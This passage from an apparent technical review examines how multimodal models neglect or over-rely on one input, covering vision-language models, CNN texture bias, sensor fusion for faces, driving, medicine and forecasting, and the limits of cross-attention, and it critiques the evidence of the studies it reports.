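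The models' mistakes say more about the models. Cho and colleagues took the questions that do need several images and collected the answers each model gave when it had only one of them. They then checked how often its wrong answers with all the images repeated one of these:

| Model | Wrong answers that repeat a one-image answer | Expected by chance | Same, leaving out text-only answers | Expected by chance |
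|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.6% | 46.2% | 68.7% | 46.0% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 81.1% | 53.4% | 69.3% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 75.4% | 48.8% | 65.7% | 48.3% |

The chance rate is about half because each question has several images, and the model's answers from each image alone can cover many of the wrong options. The right-hand columns exclude wrong answers that the model also gave with no images. The gap is smaller there, so some of the repeated answers came from the wording, but a gap of 17 to 23 points remains. All 31 open models that the team tested repeated their one-image answers more often than chance.

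If models often answer from a single image, we would expect this pattern. It doesn't prove that any particular mistake happened this way, since a wrong option might seem plausible from one image and still seem plausible after the model has compared them all.

Newer commercial models still get many such questions wrong. On ASTERISM-Lite, a set of 400 questions chosen because open models did badly on them, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 64.1% and GPT-6-Astra 62.8%. These scores don't separate errors caused by the single-image shortcut from other errors, such as misreading a chart.

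### When the text contradicts the image

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, built a conflict test for images and text by adding a short description to each image and question. Some descriptions supported the right answer, some supported a wrong one, and some were unrelated passages from Wikipedia. The prompt warned that the text might contain errors. Among questions where a model gave different answers from the image alone and from the text alone, they computed

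text preference = answers that follow the text / answers that follow either the text or the image

The ten models were all from 2024 or earlier. These are some of the results on VQA v2 when the description was wrong:

| Model | Accuracy without description | With wrong description | Text preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29% |
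| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 68% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 86% |

The preference ratio alone doesn't show how much a wrong description reduces accuracy. Qwen2-VL-7B has about the same text preference as GPT-4o, yet its accuracy fell 35 points, compared with 8 for GPT-4o. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither the image nor the text, so it misses cases where a wrong description causes an error that doesn't match the description.

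A larger language model helped somewhat, as the two LLaVA-NeXT rows show. Putting the text before the image made another model, Phi3.5, follow the text more. Telling the model to focus on the image did little. Qwen2-VL-7B's average text preference was 14.2% with that prompt and 16.8% with a prompt to focus on the text. Models also followed the text more when their confidence was high in what the text implied and low in what the image showed, which is a reasonable way to combine two uncertain sources.

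One of the tests, which is relevant to phishing detection, asked the model to identify a website's brand from a screenshot and the page's HTML. A phishing site can put any brand name in its HTML. With misleading HTML, Molmo-7B-D fell from 87.4% to 41.4%, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet did no worse.

Deng and colleagues suggest that the preference comes from training on far more text than image data. They support this with an upper bound on the model's expected error on image questions, which rises as the share of pure text in the training data grows. But the bound can rise without the actual error rising, so the theorem doesn't establish the cause. Whatever the cause, a short round of further training reduced the preference in LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Training on 1,000 examples, some with misleading descriptions, raised the model's accuracy under wrong descriptions from 28.7% to 71.3%.

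*Cross-Modal Attention Analysis and Optimization in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports a related effect in CLIP, a 2021 model that scores how well a text fits an image. Conflicting text lowered CLIP's accuracy by 27.5% on average, and by 9.8% after further training. The evidence is narrow because it comes from one small model and 1,000 synthetic pictures of geometric shapes.

The conflicting information can also come from the model's own knowledge. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) altered classic visual illusions so that the well-known answer was no longer right, and many models still gave that answer.

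### Where the visual information goes unused

If a model gives the wrong answer about an image, either its vision encoder missed the relevant detail or the language model failed to use it. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared open vision-language models with direct readouts of their vision encoders on tasks such as judging depth and matching points between photos. The full models did much worse than their encoders, often close to chance, even though visual features stayed readable through all the layers of the language model. Fine-tuning the language model improved performance more than fine-tuning the encoder or the connection between them.

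*Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) describes the same pattern for the slant of a textured surface. A linear probe on the visual features of Qwen2.5-VL-3B explained 83% of the variation in one measure of slant and 99% in another, but vision-language models failed when asked about slant in words.

These results differ from those for the heart-sound classifier that Khan's team studied, whose neglected branch had learned almost nothing. Vision-language models usually start with an encoder already trained on images, so a weak gradient in joint training does not leave it undeveloped. The neglect must therefore happen after the encoder, which is consistent with the idea that a language model uses only the information that lies along text-like directions.

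In all such comparisons, the probe is trained on examples of its one task, whereas the vision-language model usually has to answer without any. Some of the gap between them may therefore come from the probe's training rather than from the model ignoring the image.

### The blue banana

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside ten open models when a picture contradicts common knowledge, for example by showing a blue banana. They converted the numbers at each layer into a provisional answer, as if the model stopped there, and tracked the scores for "blue" and "yellow".

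In most cases "blue" overtook "yellow" between a third and three quarters of the way through and stayed ahead. The final score usually favoured the colour in the image, even though general knowledge opposed it. This happened in 58% of cases for InternVL2-8B and 96% for LLaVA-OneVision. Larger versions of the weaker models favoured the image more often. The share rose from 58% to 87% as InternVL2 grew from 8 to 26 billion parameters, and from 75% to 96% as Qwen2-VL grew from 7 to 72 billion.

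The team compared the model's internal representations of the blue banana with those of an ordinary yellow one to test whether a model that answered "yellow" had failed to encode the blue. The difference was about as large when the answer was wrong as when it was right. Linear probes could also recover the colour from early layers about equally well in both cases. The team concludes that the model encodes the colour but that its prior overrides this information.

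Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues report that the gap between the two scores at the last layer predicts success far better than the strength of the encoding. But the model picks its answer from those scores, so the gap and success are almost guaranteed to be closely related. The researchers also copied the internal numbers from the yellow-banana run into the blue-banana run, which switched between 60% and 84% of the answers to the usual colour. This confirms that the copied numbers carry the colour information, but it doesn't explain why the model sometimes disregards it.

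### Two places to lose a match

Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, used a stricter comparison and found that where the loss occurs depends on the task. Each question has a marked point or shape in one image, and the model must choose which of four options in a second image matches it. The vision encoder processes the images separately, so only the language model can compare them.

In the simplest task, the shapes were meaningless squiggles and the correct option was an exact copy. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41% correctly. A readout that compared the features at the marked locations scored 100%, but it was given those locations, and it needed only the encoder's output because the copies had identical pixels. Zhang therefore trained a fairer probe on only the activations at the position where the model produces its answer, and it scored 64%. After correcting for the model's bias towards certain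 answer letters, the probe still scored 21 points higher than the model, so the result of the comparison was available at that position but the model's output didn't reflect it.

The model failed at an earlier stage when matching corresponding parts of different objects, such as the same point on two different animals. The probe at the answer position scored 43%, no better than the model's own 44%, but a readout of the relevant image regions scored 16 points higher than the probe. The language model's visual tokens therefore held useful information that never reached the answer position. InternVL3.5-8B and Gemma-3-12B showed the same two patterns.

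Zhang also tested whether the information the probe detected influenced the answer. Deleting it, or making it two or four times stronger, changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. A successful probe therefore shows that information is present, but not that amplifying it would make the model answer correctly.

This work also disputes an explanation in *VLMs Need Words* (2026), which proposes that models turn what is in an image into words and compare the words, and so do badly with things that have no name. In Zhang's tests, the model was more accurate on familiar shapes than on squiggles, but so was the probe, by a similar amount. The gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's therefore differed by less than 3 points between the two kinds of shape. This suggests that a lack of names makes the task harder but doesn't explain why the model leaves information unused.

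The comparison depends on a few attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention within a layer. Zhang found 32 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B that link the second image to the first. Scrambling where these heads attended in the first image, while keeping their total attention to it the same, lowered accuracy by up to 32 points. Doing the same to other heads lowered it by at most 7.

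Highlighting the parts of an image relevant to a question can help a model use some of the evidence it would otherwise ignore, without any training. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used attention in a model's deeper layers to locate those parts, then masked the input to make them stand out. This improved accuracy in models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families.

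## Texture, depth, sound and medical records: evidence from sensor fusion

A colour photo of a cat shows both an outline and fur, and a network could learn to recognise cats from either. Which one it learns affects what a depth camera can add, because the camera measures shape but not fur.

### Texture as the easy cue

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos and colleagues tested image networks on pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, like the cat with elephant skin. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. The team computed

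shape bias = answers that match the shape / answers that match either the shape or the texture

People scored 96%, while ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network (CNN) that builds its features from small neighbouring patches, scored 22%. The team then trained the same network on photos repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. Its score rose to 81%, so the preference for texture depended heavily on the training data.

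Like the text preference that Deng's team computed, this score leaves out answers that match neither cue, so it doesn't measure ability. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% scores 80%. Another that names each in 40% of images scores 50%, although it recognises five times as many shapes. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez point out in *Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations in Deep Neural Network Models* that newer models score closer to people, but that doesn't establish that these models recognise shapes well.

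In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture or colour one at a time, rather than forcing networks to choose between them, and measured how well the networks still classified the images. CNNs relied mainly on local shape, such as an ear or an eye. An online explainer of the paper, *Are CNNs Actually Texture Biased?*, reports that performance fell to about 15% when images were cut into patches and shuffled. It also notes that shuffling may destroy more than shape, and that blurring, which removes texture, damages fine outlines too. Models for medical images depended more on colour and texture, so the result for everyday photos does not apply to every kind of imaging.

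The two findings are compatible because a network may need local shape to do well on ordinary photos and still follow texture when shape and texture conflict. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, defends the original claim on this basis. The full paper, *Position*, ran both kinds of test on the same simple images and found that standard CNNs relied on texture over global shape whenever the cues competed. It attributes part of the dispute to researchers mistaking sensitivity to local contours for an understanding of whole shapes.

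*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) gave earlier evidence that many networks handle whole shapes badly. It tested networks on silhouettes of objects filled with the surfaces of other objects. Shape had some influence on how a network classified artefacts, but little or none on how it classified animals. The networks also failed on glass figurines and line drawings.

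Later tests cover far more models. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested more than 1,000 models on objects whose outlines were broken into fragments, and the vast majority failed. ntv's *KI scheitert oft an simplen Silhouetten* (September 2026) reported on a study in which more than 200 models had trouble with coarse silhouettes that people recognise reliably. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) gave the example of cats that AI labelled as a crossword puzzle.

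Models could also fail on silhouettes because silhouettes look unusual. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) controls for this by arranging the same patches into two different pictures. Each picture shows an object from one of nine categories, and a model gets credit only if it classifies both correctly. Random guessing would succeed about once in 81 attempts, and a model that ignored how the patches were arranged could not tell the pictures apart.

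Kayyam goes further, arguing that the texture bias comes from the architecture of CNNs, so more data will not fix it. The jump from 22% to 81% after training on repainted photos is hard to reconcile with the strong form of that claim. In the study of fragmented outlines, models trained on more data also showed a stronger human-like preference for fragments that follow the outline. Training clearly affects which cue a CNN uses, though neither result shows that a CNN can match people on global shape.

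Ordinary CNNs tend to follow texture when it conflicts with shape, and they make little use of an object's overall arrangement, but they do not depend on texture alone.

This matters for a robot or car with a geometric sensor. A depth map contains an object's shape without the pattern on its surface. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) explains that colour images also contain some of this geometry, in shading, shadows and contours inside the outline. But an encoder that relies on local detail may not extract it, so the depth map has more to add. If the same local detail is enough to fit the training labels, gradient starvation would limit what the depth encoder learns, and the model would probably rely mainly on the colour images.

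### When depth dominates colour

Results on CASIA-SURF go the other way. This dataset tests whether a system can tell a live face from a printed photo of one, using colour, depth and infrared images. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Plug, Play, and Fortify*, trained a network on all three inputs and then removed some of them at test time. For comparison, they trained separate networks on each combination:

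| Inputs at test time | Accuracy, trained on all three | Accuracy, trained on these inputs only |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, depth and infrared | 98.12% | 98.12% |
| Depth and infrared | 97.79% | 97.46% |
| Colour and depth | 96.20% | 97.03% |
| Colour and infrared | 92.24% | 94.68% |
| Depth | 95.21% | 97.29% |
| Infrared | 90.94% | 92.46% |
| Colour | 80.10% | 91.06% |

The joint network's performance fell by 0.3 percentage points without colour, 1.9 without infrared and 5.9 without depth. Depth matters most because a printed photo reproduces a face's colours well but not its three-dimensional shape, so the depth map is nearly enough to tell a photo from a real face.

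The results from the separate networks split the 5.9-point loss into two parts. A network trained without depth reached 94.68%, 3.4 points below the full system, so that part of the loss reflects information that colour and infrared did not provide. The other 2.4 points arise because the joint network handles colour and infrared worse than a network trained on just those two. This may be partly because the joint network was not used to missing an input, and partly because it underused colour and infrared during training.

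Colour shows the clearest sign of neglect. Given only colour, the joint network scored 11 points below the network trained on colour, compared with gaps of 2.1 points for depth and 1.5 for infrared. Missing inputs that the joint network didn't encounter in training should affect all three scores, so they don't easily explain why colour's gap is about five times as large as depth's.

Adding colour raised accuracy by at most 0.7 points when depth and infrared were working, so the weak colour branch is a serious fault only if the depth camera can fail.

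Lu and colleagues propose that the dominant input can be predicted from the images themselves. To compute their metric, they cut each image into patches of 8 by 8 pixels, separate gradual changes in brightness from rapid ones, and divide the first by the second. Depth maps are smooth, so their ratio was about 2.3 × 10¹⁰, compared with 1.0 × 10⁹ for infrared and 1.8 × 10⁸ for colour. The higher an input's ratio, the more losing that input hurt performance. They argue that this is because networks learn gradually varying patterns first.

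However, the metric never uses the labels, so it would rank the inputs in the same order for every task, even though the dominant input changes with the task. On NYU-Depth V2, a network must assign every pixel of an indoor scene to one of 40 classes, and is scored on the average overlap between predicted and true regions. One network scored 47.5% with both inputs, 41.3% without depth and 38.8% without colour, so colour mattered more. Depth maps of rooms are presumably smooth too, but they can't distinguish a poster from the wall behind it.

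The team used the metric to reduce the weight of the dominant input's loss and gradient during training. In the SF-MD network, accuracy on colour alone rose from 83.9% to 92.1%, and accuracy with all three inputs rose from 97.4% to 98.9%. This supports the view that the colour branch had been undertrained. But the change also gave each input its own output and loss, which could have improved accuracy even without the metric. In MMANet, which already handled missing inputs better, average accuracy rose, but accuracy with all three inputs fell from 99.1% to 98.7%.

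Driving systems also rely on geometry. Many combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. In *MetaBEV* (2023), Ge, Chen and colleagues removed one sensor at a time on nuScenes, a dataset of street scenes. Their detector reached 69.2% on the dataset's detection score without cameras, higher than earlier systems had scored with both sensors. Without lidar, it beat BEVFusion, a standard fusion model, by 35.5 points, so the camera images must have held much information that BEVFusion could not use without lidar. Lidar's advantage makes sense because the task is to place three-dimensional boxes around objects, and lidar measures their positions directly.

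### Early blurring in anomaly detection

Long, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection*, studied systems that use colour and depth images to detect defects in products such as bagels and candy canes. They tracked how much each encoder was learning by measuring the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which they computed as the average squared size of the loss gradient over the encoder's parameters. The curves for colour and depth looked similar when each encoder was trained alone, but in joint training one rose well above the other early on.

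A large gradient shows that the loss is sensitive to an encoder's parameters at that moment. It does not show that the finished model uses the input, so the team also ran experiments in the style of Kleinman's work on critical learning periods. They blurred one or both inputs at the start of training, then continued with sharp images. The scores below are AUCs, in percent, for telling defective items from sound ones:

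| Training on MVTec 3D-AD | CFM | EasyNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.4 | 92.6 |
| Colour blurred at the start | 88.2 | 82.5 |
| Depth blurred at the start | 86.8 | 85.4 |
| Both blurred at the start | 78.4 | 74.8 |
| Both blurred at the start, then 200 extra epochs | 79.3 | 75.0 |
| Both blurred later | 94.1 | 91.8 |

CFM normally trains for 50 epochs, yet 200 additional epochs recovered only 0.9 of the 17 points lost. Blurring the same inputs later did little harm.

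The results support a critical period more clearly than they support competition between inputs. Blurring both inputs lowered the score by about as much as the two separate blurs added together, with drops of 17.0 points against 15.8 for CFM and 17.8 against 17.3 for EasyNet. We would expect this if each encoder were simply harmed by its own bad start. If the damage came from one input getting ahead, blurring both should do less harm than blurring one, because it handicaps both.

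The sensor that mattered more also differed between the two systems, although both were trained on the same dataset. Early blurring of depth hurt CFM more than early blurring of colour did, and the reverse was true of EasyNet.

Long and colleagues slow the dominant encoder by penalising large changes to its weights while its gradient measure is rising quickly. They also train the two encoders to extract shared information. Together, these two changes raised the scores from 95.4 to 96.1 and from 92.6 to 93.8. The gains are small compared with the damage from blurring, which suggests that the imbalance in normal training was far milder than the one the researchers created, or that the method fixed only part of it.

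### A diagnosis from the notes

Medical records combine images with text that someone wrote after seeing the patient, and often the image too. *UniMod* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model, InternVL2.5-8B, on two such datasets. In one, the model had to detect glaucoma from retinal photographs and clinical notes. In the other, CheXpert Plus, it had to detect fluid around the lungs from chest X-rays and radiologists' reports.

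The notes can give the answer away. The word "glaucoma" appeared in 98.6% of the eye notes, and 97% of the radiologists' conclusions mentioned "effusion", the term for the fluid. The team therefore removed diagnostic terms, drug names and procedures from the eye notes, and cut any sentence about fluid from the X-ray reports. Text still beat images on both tasks, as these AUC scores on held-out patients show:

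| Training | Glaucoma | Fluid around the lungs |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.734 | 0.909 |
| Text only | 0.814 | 0.961 |
| Both, standard | 0.716 | 0.908 |
| Both, UniMod | 0.850 | 0.966 |

Gu and colleagues attribute the poor result of standard training to a text shortcut. Their main evidence is that the loss of the fused prediction fell to 0.026 by the end of training, while the loss of the image-only prediction remained at 0.774. On the X-ray data, the standard model's AUC was 0.91 from text and 0.33 from the image.

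Both comparisons overstate what is missing from the image features. The image-only loss of 0.774 is worse than the 0.693 that comes from guessing. But standard training optimises only the fused prediction, so we would expect a poor image-only loss even if the image features were good.

The AUC of 0.33 suggests that the image features hold some information, because reversing every image score would give 0.67. With 2,000 test patients, 0.33 is too far from 0.5 to be due to chance. Training a probe on the features would show how much information they hold.

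A text shortcut also can't fully explain the glaucoma result. A model that learned to use the notes and ignore the photographs should have an AUC of about 0.814, like the text-only model. The standard joint model scored 0.716, below both single-input models. Its AUC fell only to 0.703 when the photograph was removed at test time, which suggests it used the image only lightly. Without the notes, it fell to 0.627. So the model depended more on the text, but it used the text badly too. Overfitting may be part of the reason, since the fused loss was close to zero after training on just 7,000 patients.

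UniMod adds separate losses for the image-only and text-only predictions, so each input has to support a diagnosis by itself. It also trains the model to give similar features to the image and text from the same patient, and to patients with the same diagnosis. On the X-ray data, UniMod reduced the gap between text and image from 0.58 to 0.06. On the glaucoma data, it raised the AUC without the notes from 0.627 to 0.736, about the same as for a model trained only on photographs.

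When both inputs were present, UniMod beat the text-only model by 0.036 on glaucoma but by only 0.005 on the X-rays. A radiologist has already put most of what matters in the X-ray into the report, so adding the image to the report helps the model little. The neglected image branch is a much bigger problem for a hospital that wants a prediction before anyone has written the report.

### Forecasts that ignore the text

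Some forecasting systems combine a series of past numbers with written reports, such as outbreak bulletins for predicting the spread of disease. In *Does Text Actually Help?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked whether two such systems, MM-TSFlib and TaTS, respond to what the reports contain. They tested both systems on Time-MMD, a benchmark covering nine subjects, from agriculture to traffic.

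Their most direct test removes the text and measures

divergence = mean squared change in the forecast / mean squared error of the forecast

With a forecasting network called PatchTST, TaTS had a divergence of exactly zero on most of the nine subjects, meaning that removing the reports did not change its forecasts. Yet TaTS had a lower error than PatchTST without text on most subjects, for example 1.357 instead of 1.652 on health. An improvement that remains without the text can't come from the text's content at test time, so Nguyen and colleagues credit the architecture. A divergence of exactly zero is also odd if the model learned to neglect the text during training, because that usually leaves weights small but not zero. The text may have had no working route to the output in those configurations.

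A second measurement fits the starvation account better. In MM-TSFlib, the gradient for the text branch fell to about 1% of the gradient for the numerical branch within 500 training steps on the environment data and never recovered.

The paper also concludes from the low effective rank of both systems' text features that every report produced nearly the same output. That doesn't follow, because features with an effective rank of 1 can still vary along a line. A text branch that produced only one useful number, such as an expected rise in cases, would have a rank of 1 and could improve the forecast.

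Nguyen and colleagues blame the neglect on autocorrelation, the tendency of a series to resemble its own recent past. If the correlation between one month and the next is 0.95, last month's value explains 90% of the variance, and the text can explain at most the remaining 10%, much of which may be noise. The datasets are also small. Eight of the nine have fewer than 2,000 time points, and the security data have only 297, so a network has few examples to learn what a report implies.

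Their own system, REST-TS, gives the text branch a task that can't be done from the numerical data alone. A slowly updated copy of the numerical network makes a forecast, and the text branch learns to predict the error in that forecast. The system first removes rapid fluctuations from the error, on the assumption that no report could predict them. In the main comparison, with four forecasting networks, REST-TS beat the version without text in 35 of 36 cases. It also had the highest divergence of the three systems.

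This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the reports do contain useful information. Divergence shows only that the text changes the forecast, which may not improve it, and the extra training objective might help for other reasons. A better test would be to replace each report with one from another period and check whether the error rises. The gains also depend on the forecasting network. With Informer, an older design, REST-TS did worse than numbers alone on health (1.375 against 1.278) and on the benchmark's social data (0.962 against 0.870).

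### Which input dominates

The dominant sensor depends on the task. Depth works better than colour for detecting printed faces, but worse for labelling rooms. In most of these studies, the dominant input is the one that best predicts the answer by itself, often because it measures the answer almost directly. For example, lidar measures positions, a clinical note contains a doctor's judgement, and last month's value is close to this month's. Sound also fits this pattern, because joint training on the sound-centred VGGSound clips weakened the video encoder more than the audio encoder.

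A strong score alone does not always mean that an input is hard to replace, though. Lu and colleagues also tested RFNet, which outlines brain tumours from four kinds of MRI scan and can work with some of them missing. The table compares it with two of the tasks above, with all scores out of 100:

| Task | Score from each input alone | Points lost without each input |
|---|---|---|
| Printed faces | Depth 97.3, infrared 92.5, colour 91.1 | Depth 5.9, infrared 1.9, colour 0.3 |
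| Glaucoma | Text 81.4, image 73.4 | Text 8.9, image 1.3 |
| Brain tumours | FLAIR 85.2, T2 85.1, T1 with contrast 75.0, T1 72.0 | FLAIR 2.4, T2 0.8, T1 0.7, T1 with contrast 0.4 |

FLAIR and T2 scans are equally useful alone, but removing FLAIR from the full set of scans lowers performance three times as much as removing T2. The other scans apparently make up for most of what T2 shows but less of what FLAIR shows. Engineers therefore have to test the joint model with each sensor removed to find out which sensor failure would do the most damage.

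When two inputs are about equally good, details of the network and its training can determine which one the network relies on more. The defect detectors had similar learning curves when trained on colour and depth separately, but training on both together produced a clear imbalance. Wu's team found an imbalance even when the two inputs were identical.

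## What cross-attention can and cannot prevent

If a network's design affects which input it relies on, a better fusion layer might stop it from neglecting either one. Cross-attention is the usual candidate. Its formula is

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where the rows of Q are queries from one input, the rows of K and V are keys and values from the other, and d is the length of a query. To turn a query's scores into weights, the softmax exponentiates each one and divides by the total.

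Suppose an image patch showing the mug's handle has a four-dimensional query, and its dot products with the keys of three points in the point cloud are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0, and the softmax gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values are the points' distances from the camera, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.5 metres, the patch receives their weighted average, 0.89 metres.

Cross-attention usually lets the image stream retrieve the information it needs from the point cloud, but that doesn't mean the layer will learn to do so. The argument that cross-attention prevents collapse is that retrieving useful information lowers the loss, and since training also lowers the loss, the trained model will use both inputs.

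### Ways to fetch nothing

Most attention layers have a residual path, which adds the fetched content to the original features:

new image features = image features + W × fetched content

If training leaves the learned matrix W at zero, the image features pass through unchanged and the point cloud has no effect. The softmax weights still add up to one, so an attention map could show the patch attending to the handle even though no information from the point cloud reaches the output. An attention map is therefore weak evidence that a model uses an input.

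Designers often want the model to be able to ignore the second input, because that input may be faulty. *When Depth Hurts* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds the most prominent object in a photo using geometry estimated from the same photo. The system multiplies the fetched features by a learned gate that starts at zero. A separate reliability map controls how much geometry is added at each pixel, so the system can rely mostly on appearance.

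A gate at zero also blocks the gradient to the attention layer behind it. At first only the gate can learn, and its gradient depends on the error that remains. If the model can already fit the training data from the image alone, that gradient is small and the gate may barely open. Wang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by also training the geometry branch to imitate an existing depth model, which gives the branch its own training signal.

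The second step of the argument fails for a similar reason. Fetching can lower the loss only while some loss remains. In the earlier example, once colour had brought the score to 4, the error signal was only 0.018, and an attention layer reading the point cloud would receive that same signal.

Attention can make the imbalance worse. *RollingQ* (Ni, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studies a layer in which a single learned query attends to sound and video features together. Each input's attention weight scales the gradient that reaches it through its values. If sound gets 90% of the weight, it gets about nine times as much gradient by this route as video does. Its features then improve faster and receive still more attention.

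They tested this on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of video clips showing 31 kinds of action. The attention model reached 67.0% accuracy, slightly below the 68.0% of plain concatenation. It gave most of its attention to the sound, although a video-only model (57.0%) was more accurate than a sound-only one (53.9%). When the researchers replaced the sound with random noise, most of the attention stayed on the noise. In a test with increasing amounts of noise, accuracy fell to 34.7%. The images were intact throughout, so a model that switched to the video should have scored closer to 57%.

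Their remedy, RollingQ, compares how closely the query matches the average key of each input. If the two matches differ too much, it rotates the query towards the neglected input, and training continues. This raised accuracy to 69.3% on clean clips and 40.6% at the highest noise level. The model shifted its attention away from noisy sound more than before, but its accuracy remained 16 points below that of the video-only model.

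### When there is only one key

Attention can select only if it has something to choose between. With a single key and score s, the softmax weight is

eˢ / eˢ = 1

whatever the query is. The output is always the one available value, and the matrices that produce queries and keys receive no gradient. With a residual path, the layer simply adds a linear function of one input to the other, which a linear layer after concatenation can do as well. Using several attention heads doesn't help, since each of them has the same lone key.

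This happens whenever an encoder summarises its input as one vector. Tang's team appears to do this in the robot policy described earlier, reducing the image and the point cloud to one feature vector each before applying attention in both directions. *Token-Region Guided Cross-Attention Fusion for Multimodal Affect Interpretation* (2026) describes a model in which words attend to image regions, but it also allows a version with one vector for the whole image, copied once per word. Copying the vector does not change the result, because identical keys get equal weights and the average of identical values is the same value.

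*SFusion* (2022) deliberately uses the same arithmetic. It computes softmax weights across the inputs at each point of a 3D image. If only one input is available, its weight is 1 and its features pass through unchanged, so the network can still run.

### Compared with concatenation

In Zhou and Xie (2026), in *Feature Alignment Determines Fusion Strategy*, the task was to decide whether a caption belonged to a photo. The features came from CLIP, whose training had already placed matching images and texts close together. Concatenation was more accurate at every size of dataset:

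| Examples | Concatenation | Cross-attention |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 77.9% | 73.5% |
| 4,096 | 85.2% | 80.0% |
| 8,192 | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| 16,384 | 93.3% | 89.2% |

Zhou and Xie propose that cross-attention is useful for learning how two inputs correspond. CLIP features already capture this correspondence, so the extra parameters only increase the amount of data the model needs.

The paper's evidence for this explanation is poor. It reports that cross-attention wins with features that were not aligned in advance, but gives no scores for that comparison. It also adds noise to the CLIP features to degrade their alignment. If the explanation is right, this should help cross-attention, but concatenation's lead grew from 1.3 to 2.8 points. At higher noise both methods scored 83.3%, which the paper calls chance level, although guessing on its balanced task should give 50%.

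Another problem is that the reported model must work differently from its formulas. The formulas use one vector per input and no residual path, so the attention weight would always be 1 and the output would depend only on the image. Such a model could not judge whether a caption fits the image and would score about 50%, but the reported model reached 89.2%.

The accuracy table and Ni's result on Kinetics-Sounds are still evidence that cross-attention is not always the better choice. But the table is weak evidence about collapse, because matching captions to photos requires both inputs, and a model that neglected either would have failed outright. Comparing how well the two methods resist neglect requires a task that can mostly be solved from one input.

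### Depth as a guide to colour

Some designs fix which input guides how the network processes the other. *MICDrop* (Yang, Hoyer and colleagues, 2024) does this for a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. The network learns from labelled video-game images and unlabelled real photos, so it must handle differences in how surfaces look. Its colour encoder is pretrained and frozen, while a new encoder processes estimated depth maps.

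Depth supplies both the queries and the keys, and colour supplies the values:

fetched content = softmax(Q(depth) K(depth)ᵀ / √d) V(colour)

The network thus averages colour features from places with similar depth features. The back of a truck may look like part of a building, but its depth varies smoothly, which can help the network treat the truck as one object. A second branch passes on depth features from close around each point, where a sudden change in depth often marks the edge of a pole or sign.

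The network adds the output of both branches to the original colour features through a residual path, so it could still learn to ignore depth. To discourage that, Yang and colleagues hide blocks of the colour features during training and hide the depth features everywhere else, so the network receives only colour or only depth at each location.

On real street scenes, the average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 68.3% without depth to 70.1% with the full method, of which the masks accounted for one point. The researchers also tried other ways of combining the features, keeping the masks in each case:

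| Fusion method | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| No depth | 68.3% |
| Depth-guided cross-attention alone | 68.1% |
| Adding depth features to colour features | 69.3% |
| Local depth branch alone | 69.7% |
| Cross-attention and local branch | 70.1% |

Cross-attention alone was no better than leaving depth out, and its results varied more between runs than any other method's. It added 0.4 points when combined with the local branch.

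The masks may have made the attention less effective. Where depth is visible, colour is hidden, so the places with informative keys have blank values. The places with visible colour all have the same blank key, so on a masked example a query can't distinguish between the visible colour features and can only weight them equally. The network also trains on unmasked examples, where it can learn to select, but the masking might still explain why the attention had so little effect by itself.

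The full method improved four existing systems by 0.7 to 1.8 points, so the estimated depth was useful. But the masks apply only during training, where they make a colour-only strategy less effective. They don't guarantee that the finished network uses depth when colour is also available.

### Protecting the strongest input

Ordinary cross-attention often runs in both directions, so a strong input also takes in features from weaker ones. In *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion*, Kenneth, Khosmood and Edalat argue that this can damage the strong input, a problem they call strong-modality collapse. This is almost the reverse of the neglect discussed so far, because the most useful input is the one that suffers.

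Their main dataset, MultiHuSE, contains 2,407 clips of actors performing lines in five styles of humour. Text is the best single input, followed by sound and then video. In their design, Inverted Asymmetric Fusion (IAF), the text features skip the attention layer and go to a frozen copy of the text-only classifier. Sound and video attend to the other inputs, including text, and each has its own classifier. A small network sets the weights for summing the three sets of scores. Before these steps, the team strengthens the weaker encoders by distillation, as Chaudhuri's team also does.

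To see what fusion does to each input, they isolate its pathway, meaning that they classify from that input's features alone and skip the final combination. The table gives the results for two text encoders (BERT and E5) and two video encoders (VideoMAE and PE-Core):

| Encoders | Text alone | Text pathway after symmetric fusion | Symmetric fusion, all inputs | IAF, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
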